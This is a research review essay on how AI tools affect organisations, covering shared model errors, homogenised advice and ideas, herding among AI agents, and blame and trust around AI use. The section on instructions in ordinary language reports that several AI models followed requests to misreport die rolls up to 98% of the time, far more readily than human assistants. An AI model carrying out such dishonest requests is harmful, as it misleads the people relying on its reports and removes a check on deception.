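Similar mistakes can do more harm in most offices than similar metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

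Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. A firm that buys two of the best models to check each other may therefore get less independent checking than it expects.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models failed questions, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often did not select it.

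Two models may give the same wrong answer because the mistake is an easy one to make, not because they work in similar ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong option. People might choose it too. The cause matters for explaining the errors, but in either case a firm can't rely on a second model to catch errors that both models make.

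Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect hiring. They had 20 models rate 60 CVs against job descriptions and assumed that each firm would interview its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms with the same vacancy used one model, they would all reject the same 75% of applicants. When each firm used a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

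Using different models therefore helped many applicants, although the firms' decisions were still far from independent. Some agreement is desirable, since every competent recruiter should reject an applicant who can't do the job. The simulation didn't compare the models with human recruiters, so it doesn't show that AI makes hiring decisions more alike than they already are.

### Whether managers get the same advice

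Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, used 20 business dilemmas to test whether an AI assistant changes its recommendation when a company's circumstances change. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the levels, or stop production and look for the source. Park presented each dilemma neutrally, then added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers to each version.

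He expected alignment, the training developers use to make models safe, honest and unlikely to cause harm, to make models favour options such as stopping production. To isolate the effect of training, he compared a small Llama model before and after the stage that teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. He also tested two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

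The table covers the dilemmas in which each model favoured the cautious option at first. A reversal means the model chose the other option in more than half of its answers under one kind of pressure. The changes are calculated by subtraction.

| | Cautious answers, neutral | Cautious answers, under pressure | Change in points | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before this training | 58% | 43% | 15 | 20 of 30 |
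| Llama after this training | 92% | 82% | 10 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 74% | 26 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | 2 | 1 of 60 |

Without added pressure, both commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the cautious answer every time in all 20 dilemmas, so two firms using products from different vendors would have received identical recommendations. Under pressure, the models differed in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, where GPT-5-mini reversed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%. Neither model reversed its recommendation in dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

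Park explains the results with what he calls a behavioural feasible set, the range of recommendations a model can give within the limits set by its developer. If the model chooses the cautious option with probability *p* by default, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is:

minimum shift = ½ × ln(1 / (4*p*(1 − *p*)))

Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, gives the size of the shift. It is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to overturn. Park can't observe the limit a developer has set, so the formula describes how large the obstacle would be if there were one, but doesn't show that there is.

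Counting reversals also makes the untrained Llama model look more flexible than it was. Its answers started close to an even split, so a small shift was enough to reverse its recommendation. GPT-5-mini's answers moved further on average but reversed less often.

It is also unclear how often a good adviser should have changed its advice. The threat of bankruptcy gives a firm a reason to save money, but it doesn't make contaminated food safer. Park deliberately kept the prompts simple, used small models and didn't compare them with human advisers, so his tests don't establish his conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. They do show that a firm can inherit a model's strong default without choosing it.

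That default can include whose interests come first. Park asked both versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. After the training, the share of answers that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

The evidence on broader strategic advice is mixed. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites recent tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but had difficulty setting a company apart from its competitors. But *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) found that describing a company's culture substantially changed models' answers on sustainability, and that different models could give fundamentally different advice. A manager who describes the company in detail may therefore get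 more distinctive advice than one who asks a general question, at least where the model has no strong default.

### Tested ways to restore variety

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of getting more varied product ideas, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows their diversity score, which is one minus the average similarity between ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
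|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most varied single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting and revising in steps | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary request | 0.679 |
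| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate session | 0.452 |

The ideas in the last row, which is the closest to an office where employees separately ask the same assistant the same question, were by far the least varied. When a model lists many ideas in one session, its earlier suggestions are part of its input, so it can avoid repeating them. This probably explains much of the difference. A team could therefore get more variety by asking for one long list and dividing it up than by having everyone ask for a single idea.

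Personas, each describing a different imaginary user such as a nursing student who works night shifts, closed about four fifths of the gap in variety between ideas from an ordinary request and the students' ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) applies the same approach to Doshi and Hauser's story experiment by giving writers deliberately varied plot ideas. It argues that stories become alike because writers receive similar suggestions, not because AI help always has that effect.

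Ideas pooled from four models were almost as varied as the students' ideas, but the most varied of those models came nearly as close on its own. Choosing a model that gives varied ideas may therefore matter more than using several models. Newer models were not always more varied. The lowest variety score for an ordinary request came from o3-mini, released in January 2025, which repeatedly proposed desk organisers.

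Asking a model for originality is less reliable than giving it different starting points. When Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make ideas bolder, it added scents to many of them. Using stranger personas made the ideas less like the students' ideas, but they still formed clusters of similar ideas. If every employee adds "be original" to the same request, they may all get the same unusual idea.

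Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit with metaphors. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made the embeddings much more varied and the most common idea less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of the new variety may have been in the wording.

A company can also generate more ideas, since each one costs almost nothing, though someone would have to read them all. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell by only about 12%. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell by about 7%, so some ideas may remain out of reach however many the AI produces.

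These tests measured how varied the ideas were, and not whether they remained as good.

Drafting before consulting the AI doesn't always protect variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down an idea and then refined it with an AI. The refined ideas were less diverse than the first drafts, whether the AI led the work or people led it and the AI made suggestions. Teams that want to keep their original range of ideas may need to save and compare the first drafts before anyone revises them.

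People can also choose the problem and leave the solution to the AI. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o work on problems taken from students' existing ideas, the results had a diversity score of 0.739. This approach suits a company whose staff have information about customers that the model lacks, although the researchers didn't test people working with the AI this way.

### Whether variety returns without the AI

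*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that people go back to having varied ideas when they stop using AI. If they do, a company can restore variety by holding some meetings without it. Participants completed several rounds of a creative task with a list of AI ideas, a list of AI strategies for finding ideas, or no AI help. All of them then did the task without help.

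During the first stage, people who received strategies produced more similar ideas than either other group. People who received ready-made ideas produced about as varied a set as people without AI. The three groups still differed significantly after the researchers withdrew the help. Variety declined across rounds in both groups that had used AI, but held steady or rose slightly in the group that had not.

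The researchers worry that people could keep producing similar ideas after they stop using AI, particularly if they have all learned the same approach to a problem from it. A few rounds of an experiment can't show whether this would last for months at work, where people also learn from colleagues and customers.

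## Experiments on whether groups converge on an AI signal

A group may settle on an AI's forecast because its members think the forecast is right, or because each member expects the others to settle on it, even if they all doubt it. Few experiments separate these two reasons, and many of those use AI agents instead of human players.

### People who thought an AI had predicted their choice

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave people a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. Participants did not see the prediction before choosing, and nothing they did could change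 what was in the box.

Taking both boxes pays $1 more, whatever Box B holds. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may reason that people who take only Box B tend to find $3 in it. In a study of 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided what was in the box. In a second study, of 601 people, 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI and 15% with a random device. No AI had predicted anything, so the difference came from what people believed.

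Participants in the second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, although the researchers had told them nothing about it. That is slightly too low to justify giving up the dollar, even for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability *p*, people who take only Box B get 3*p* dollars on average, and people who take both get 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only Box B pays more if *p* is above two thirds. People who took only Box B gave similar estimates to people who took both, so belief in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain their choice.

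In the last study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. For some, the AI always predicted they would take only Box B, so the box was always full. The share who took only Box B stayed about the same. For the others, the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The share who took only Box B fell, but was still 30.6% in the fifth round, even though the box had been empty four times in a row.

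Overall, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But people who took only an empty box earned nothing and so had good reason to take the dollar next time, and this simpler explanation may account for much of the rise. The study had no comparison group without an AI, so it can't separate the two explanations. Either way, someone who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that the AI was getting better.

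Predictions from human experts also have this effect. When 303 people considered imaginary situations, such as a job interview, they chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 26.7% of cases if an AI had made a prediction, 36.6% if a human expert had, and 10.6% if there was no prediction. Nobody's reward depended on another person's choice in any of these studies, so they show that a supposed prediction can change what individuals do, but not that it can make a group converge.

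### People competing with an algorithm's advice

*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which rival sellers received advice from an algorithm. In the first, 107 people played ten rounds in changing groups of three. Each chose a price between 10 and 100. The player with the lowest price earned that amount and the other two got nothing, so players had a strong reason to undercut each other down to 10. The algorithm's recommended prices averaged 55. Some players knew that their whole group saw the same recommendation, others received individual ones, and a control group received no advice.

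Individual advice raised opening prices from roughly 31 without advice to about 38, though this difference is significant only on a one-sided test. Shared advice did not raise them. Players in both advised groups then learned to undercut. By the last round, prices were about 20 with individual advice and 17 with shared advice, based on curves fitted to the data. Without advice, prices stayed around 33, mainly because a few players kept setting very high prices, hoping others would join them.

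The advice still had some influence, as players with individual advice seem to have treated the recommended price as a ceiling. They priced above it only 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.8% when the researchers randomly reshuffled the recommendations across rounds.

In the second experiment, 129 people in fixed groups of three chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The market price fell by one for every unit the group made. Unbiased advice was the quantity that would have been most profitable given what a player's rivals had just produced. Collusive advice was 8.25 units lower, which pushed players towards restricting supply. The table shows approximate results for the last round, based on the linear trends that Rebholz and colleagues fitted. In theory, players would make 24.75 units each if they competed and 16.5 each if they acted together as a monopoly.

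| Advice | Units per player | Market price | Profit per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 430 |
| Unbiased, shared | 27 | 18 | 450 |
| Unbiased, individual | 25 | 26 | 600 |
| Collusive, individual | 21 | 36 | 710 |

Collusive advice kept the price about 10 above the competitive level. Individual unbiased advice brought players close to the competitive outcome, but customers would have paid even less without it, because players who received no advice overproduced.

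The researchers did not tell players that the collusive advice was biased. Each player received a separate recommendation, and the group restricted supply because all the recommendations were biased in the same direction. Firms could therefore come to act alike by privately consulting similar systems, without a public signal. Rebholz and colleagues compare this with allegations that US landlords raised rents together by using RealPage's pricing software.

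These results count against the idea that people follow an AI more closely when they know everyone else has seen its answer. Rivals who see the same price recommendation also know exactly what price to undercut. But the word "individualised" may have made the advice sound better, even though the price recommendations came from the same random distribution in both groups. In the production game, shared advice was an average for the whole group, so it suited each player less well, and nobody tested shared collusive advice. Both games also reward players for departing from what their rivals do, whereas colleagues setting a budget have to agree.

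### AI agents told to match or to differ

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, rewarded some players for agreeing but didn't show them an AI's answer. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. Some players only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match, or avoid matching, the answer of another player of the same kind. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

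| | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

The models changed their usual answers when they had to coordinate. When asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time, but when told to match another model, they chose it 78.8% of the time. AI agents can therefore settle on the same answer without communicating, and they do this better than people.

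AI models are worse than people at avoiding each other's choices. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they should pick something obscure, but copies of the same model tended to pick the same obscure thing. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave the same answer 93% of the time when told to give different ones. Models did better when the researchers told them to list many valid answers and pick one at random. This matters if, for example, several firms ask AI agents to choose launch dates that avoid their competitors'. Using different models would help, but the agents would still choose the same date more often than people would.

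### A traffic warning sent to AI agents and people

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave all players the same forecast of what others would do. Players chose between two identical roads every day. The journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all took one road. A daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. With this message, groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes.

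The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. In response, about 96% of agents crowded onto the other road, which left the recommended road quiet and raised the average journey to 95 minutes. When 47 agents were on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Agents rarely did so, and all ten groups were still stuck in this pattern after 100 rounds.

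The size of this effect depends heavily on the model. The same warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But at its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck even without the warning. All agents also had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other.

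People handled the warning much better than the agents did. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Their travel times averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw the previous day's travel times or the tip with the warning. Agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes respectively. Most people said the messages had influenced them, but some usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. The researchers think this variety may explain why the groups stayed close to an even split, but they did not test it separately.

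When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. Their journeys averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. If a company had sent the agents, it would have lost time because they made similar choices, while people who chose for themselves benefited.

Sending the warning to fewer agents also helped. When 5 of 20 agents received it and the rest saw only the previous day's times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all 20 saw only the times. A company that uses many copies of one model may therefore do better if it doesn't give every copy the same information.

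### AI agents that see what others have done

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, provides the best-known evidence that AI agents resist following the crowd. Hansen and Lee repeated an earlier experiment on 32 finance professionals, this time using four language models from 2024 and early 2025 as the traders. Traders took turns to buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time.

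In one version, the price fully reflected earlier trades, so traders always did best by following their private signal. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, the price responded too little to earlier trades, so traders could sometimes gain by ignoring their private signal and joining the majority. The agents followed their private signal in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%.

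This independence was partly a mistake. In the second version, the agents would have done better to join the majority in more than a third of their decisions, but they never did. Their written reasoning shows that in nearly two thirds of cases they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, as if the earlier trades contained no information.

Hansen and Lee then told the agents when theory favoured following the majority. With this guidance, agents in the second version followed the majority in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A bank that tunes its trading agents for profit could therefore make them herd, even if the original model rarely does.

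A newer experiment found much more herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. For all 13 models tested, seeing these counts shifted agents' recommendations away from those of agents who chose independently. When the list also put the most popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, for every model.

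On a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the counts shifted the models' recommendations about nine times as far as download counts had shifted people's choices in a similar experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when the most popular songs came first. The comparison is rough because the people listened to music and the models only read lyrics. Reasoning models followed the counts less than other models did, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when songs were listed by popularity.

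The two tasks may explain the different findings. Hansen and Lee's agents had a private signal with a stated accuracy, which they could use in calculations. Agents picking songs had only the titles to go on at first, so the counts were probably their most useful information. Choosing which of 48 project proposals to read looks more like the song task. Results from trading games also vary. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that AI traders in a simulated market reproduced patterns known from experiments on price bubbles among human traders, and that changing the AI traders' instructions made the bubbles larger or smaller.

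Using the same model doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model identical instructions to act as investors in a fund. Each could withdraw and receive 1, or stay and receive an amount that depended on what the others did. In one case, staying paid 1.10 if everyone stayed but 0.72 if the other 29 withdrew. Some copies stayed and others withdrew, because they made different assumptions about what the rest would do.

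Their decisions became more consistent when each received a slightly different private signal about the fund's prospects, and they then withdrew if their signal was below roughly the level that theory predicts. Unlike the identical instructions, the private signals gave them a common way to reason about each other. Anand and colleagues also tested simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error. These coordinated well, but if the fund could default, they learned to withdraw even when everyone would have done better by staying.

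### How to test this inside an organisation

None of these experiments with AI signals took place inside an organisation. Participants joined online and did not have to work together afterwards. No experiment combined the conditions in the market-entry example, where colleagues all see the same AI answer and have a reason to agree with each other. The closest human data are the judgements of news stories that Lu and colleagues analysed, but the participants' task did not require them to agree with anyone.

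A company could run a better test using forecasts it can soon check, such as next month's orders for each product. Teams of four would make the forecasts. Each member would receive an AI estimate and information their teammates don't have, such as recent orders from one region. In half the teams, all members would receive the same estimate and know it was shared. In the rest, each member would receive an estimate from a different model of similar accuracy, and would know this. Within each half, some teams would earn a bonus only for accuracy, and others would earn part of it for being close to their teammates' forecasts.

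If people follow the AI only because they trust it, they should give its estimate the same weight whether or not their teammates have it. If they also follow it because they expect others to, they should give a shared estimate more weight in teams that earn a bonus for agreeing. In the earlier example of Morris and Shin's model, the wish to match others raised the weight on the shared estimate from a fifth to half.

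In some rounds, members would also privately record what they think the true figure is and what they expect their teammates to forecast. If a member believes orders will be 200, expects her teammates to say 300 and submits 280, she is coordinating with them, whatever she thinks of the AI. The researchers shouldn't ask for this in every round, because writing down a private estimate could weaken the AI's influence.

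The company would need to assign whole teams to each condition, since teammates affect each other, and would need many teams to detect a modest difference. It could tell another set of teams that the same shared estimate came from the finance department, to test whether people treat an AI's figure differently from other official figures. It could use old orders for any rounds with deliberately wrong estimates, to avoid damaging its real plans. Researchers could then count how often a member whose regional figures contradict the estimate tells the team about them.

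## Experiments on who feels responsible and who is blamed

When an AI-assisted report turns out to be wrong, the person who signed it may not feel responsible, even if everyone else blames them. Experiments have tested, mostly indirectly, how responsible people feel and whom others blame. Whether the signer deserves the blame is a separate question, which depends on how much control they had over the contents and has to be settled by argument.

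### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody may deserve blame for what a learning machine does. The people who build and operate it can't predict its behaviour, so we can't hold them morally responsible or liable for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument, the less people can control a technology or intervene in what it does, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

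In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. She describes how people may assign responsibility to someone who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains in a summary of her work that in a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

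Suppose an employee signs an AI-drafted report that contains a badly wrong market estimate. On Matthias's account, neither the employee nor the AI's developer could have predicted the error, so nobody deserves blame. On Elish's account, the company blames the employee, even if a manager allowed only an hour to review 40 pages. Both accounts could be right about this report, because a company can blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

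Matthias's argument applies less well to office reports than to machines that act by themselves. An employee can't predict which figures the AI will get wrong, but can check the figures before signing the report. This gives them more control if they have enough time, access to the sources and the freedom to reject the draft. An employee who has all three and still checks nothing deserves some of the blame for an error. If a manager has withheld them, the manager deserves much of the blame.

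### Getting a machine to cheat

People may feel less responsible for a dishonest act when a machine carries it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a die-roll task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants privately saw the results of ten rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had a machine report for them. The table shows how many were honest under each arrangement.

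| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each result | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

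Participants who wanted to cheat using rules had to give an instruction such as "when the die shows 2, report 6". Those using the dial could ask for more profit and leave the machine to work out how. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions like this make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the dishonest act, even to themselves.

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. The vaguer methods didn't attract more people, although the researchers had expected them to, so there is little sign that people chose the machine to excuse dishonesty.

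The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people deliberately cheated. The dial had seven settings, and Köbis and colleagues counted only one of them as honest. Someone who set it at random had a 14% chance of counting as honest, compared with 33% for someone who picked one of the three sets of examples at random. The main findings held when the researchers compared the rolls that participants' choices led to, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on this way of counting. But the dial presented profit as a legitimate goal, and some participants may have thought choosing it was allowed.

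The stakes were also tiny. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. An employee who exaggerates a sales forecast may have far more to gain, but could also lose their job. The experiment can't show whether the larger gain or the risk would matter more.

These choices also didn't directly measure how responsible people felt. People may have felt less responsible, or they may have felt fully responsible and decided that 25 cents didn't matter.

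### Instructions in ordinary language

Employees usually tell a chatbot what to do in words, so the next experiment by Köbis and colleagues is closer to office work than the one with the dial. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a machine and for another person to report die rolls on their behalf. Participants classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

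The AI models were much more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. When the instructions asked for the maximum amount of cheating, about half of the human assistants refused, even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of these requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%, according to the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues. A junior analyst who objects to a misleading figure makes the manager decide openly whether to use it, but a manager who asks an AI assistant that doesn't object may never have to make that decision.

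Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company would find this hard to copy because it would need to anticipate each kind of dishonesty. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may refuse more often, although GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

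An employee who asks an assistant to make the strongest possible case for entering a market can get an inflated estimate of the market's size without asking for one. If she doesn't check the figures, she can truthfully say that she didn't know they were wrong. The die-roll experiments didn't test this, since participants knew what the correct reports were, but they do suggest that people take advantage of vague instructions.

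### Whether supervisors trust people who use AI

Other people may judge AI users harshly before anything has gone wrong. Meyers, Bigman and Briker tested this in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first. Workers produced a social media post and reported how many minutes they had spent on it. Detection software then classified the post as the worker's own, AI-generated or plagiarised.

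The 392 managers who acted as supervisors saw this classification but not the post. They chose whether to accept the worker's stated time or pay to check it. A supervisor earned $1.50 for accepting a true report, nothing for accepting an exaggerated one and $1.00 for checking.

Supervisors had a 68% chance of accepting the worker's time report if the worker had written the post, 24% if an AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had copied it from someone else. The figures measure trust in the time reports, not how much supervisors would blame an AI user for a mistake in the post.

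Trust may have fallen by less than the drop from 68% to 24% suggests. A supervisor who cares only about money should accept a report if she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be true, because $1.50 × 2/3 = $1.00. If her estimate falls from 70% to 60%, she should switch from accepting to checking. Many supervisors could therefore have switched after a modest loss of trust.

Some suspicion was also reasonable, because a worker who can generate a post in a minute has more room to exaggerate the time it took. But the managers also rated AI users lower on standard survey measures of trust, and these ratings remained lower after the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the workers were. This suggests that the managers' distrust went beyond the time workers claimed.

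The penalty shrank when the company explicitly encouraged AI, but neither the importance of the task nor the supervisor's own use of AI consistently reduced it. People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that the penalty was no longer statistically significant when the company encouraged AI, while HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) describes it as much smaller but not eliminated. These accounts are compatible, because a penalty can be too small for an experiment to detect reliably without being zero.

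Having no policy reduced trust about as much as banning AI did. Companies without a policy, like most of the AI-using small businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey, may therefore discourage open AI use without meaning to.

The supervisors and workers in the first study were strangers, and the supervisors couldn't look at the work. A manager who has worked with someone for years might care much less about whether an AI drafted one post. The sixth study came closer to an ordinary working relationship by asking academics about their own graduate students. According to People Matters, the academics trusted students less the more broadly those students used AI. But this is a correlation. Students who were already struggling may have used AI more, or supervisors who distrusted a student may have assumed that the student used it for everything.

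Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend some of their own money to reduce the earnings of people who had completed a task with or without AI. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied entirely on AI, and they punished heavier use more. The task paid people for effort, so participants may have seen AI use as earning money without working, whereas a company that pays for a finished report may see AI use differently.

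People seem to be more forgiving of their own AI use than of other people's. Coman and Cardon asked 1,100 professionals to judge congratulatory emails described as written with different amounts of AI help. SciTechDaily's *How AI’s “Perfect” Emails Can Backfire With Your Team* reports that people rated their own AI use similarly whether the AI had done a little or a lot. They were harsher on supervisors. 83% considered the supervisor sincere when the AI had helped a little, compared with 40% to 52% when it had done much of the writing. Sincerity matters more in congratulations than in a market report, so the gap might be smaller for routine business writing. But if it exists there too, employees may be surprised by how colleagues react when they discover how much the AI wrote.

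### Why employees may hide their use of AI

An employee who expects to lose her manager's trust for using AI has a reason to hide it. Meyers and colleagues warn that staff may respond to the penalty by continuing to use AI without disclosing it, HealthDay reports. Workers in their first study couldn't choose whether to disclose their use, because the software classified every post. The warning is therefore a prediction, and the study doesn't show how many people would conceal their use.

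*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* gives some evidence that people delegate when others can't see it. When delegation was hidden, participants handed about 41% of their decisions to a language model and expected others to do the same. Yet payoffs were about the same when people didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or a model as when they knew it was a person. Suspecting AI use did not seem to cause the damage that knowing about it can, which makes it more attractive not to disclose it.

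Concealment also makes honest statements less useful. Suppose half of a company's analysts use AI and four fifths of those users deny it. Then 44% of the analysts who say they worked without AI used it, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading "no AI used" on a memo.

Hiding the use of AI makes it harder to establish who did what after a mistake. If an analyst hides that an assistant supplied the €400 million figure in the market-entry memo, the company may conclude that she misread a source. It might then send her on a training course without checking other memos written with the same assistant for the same error.

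A company could ask everyone to state which figures they checked and against which sources, whether or not they used AI. This would give reviewers the information they most need without singling out AI users. Employees could still lie, but a reviewer can check a named source more easily than a claim about who wrote a paragraph. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

### Blame for following or overriding the AI

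The moral crumple zone suggests that people will blame an employee who follows bad AI advice, but they may also blame one who ignores it. According to Frankfurt School research described in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice*, fear of punishment can lead workers to follow an AI even when they know better. Mirko Kremer, a professor of supply chain management there, stressed the danger in healthcare and aviation, where blindly following wrong advice can have serious consequences.

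A simple calculation shows how blame could change what a professional does. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI about a diagnosis, and one of them must be right. She thinks the AI is right with probability *q*. If she follows wrong advice, she receives an amount of blame *F*. If she overrides correct advice, she receives *O*. Her expected blame is (1 − *q*) × *F* if she follows the AI and *qO* if she overrides it, so she minimises blame by following it when:

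*q* > *F* / (*F* + *O*)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, she follows the AI when she thinks it is probably right. If overriding correct advice brings three times as much blame as following wrong advice, she follows the AI whenever she thinks it has more than a 25% chance of being right, so she will accept some advice that she believes is probably wrong. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame as overriding correct advice, she follows the AI only when she is more than 75% sure that it is right, so she will reject some good advice.

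Punishing people more for AI-assisted mistakes could therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. An employer that wants staff to rely on AI appropriately needs to treat following wrong advice and rejecting correct advice alike if they do equal harm. It also needs to judge people by the evidence they had at the time, since a careful professional will sometimes reject advice that turns out to be correct.

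Hospitals may not be able to control this balance, because patients, courts and insurers also decide whom to blame. They may treat a doctor who ignored an AI's warning differently from one who followed its bad advice. Small payments in an online experiment can't reproduce the threat of losing a licence to practise.

### Naming an accountable person

A company can make one person answerable for an AI-assisted decision, so that members of a group can't blame each other. Early research on pilots gave mixed results on whether this increases checking, and giving someone formal responsibility may not be enough to make them feel responsible.

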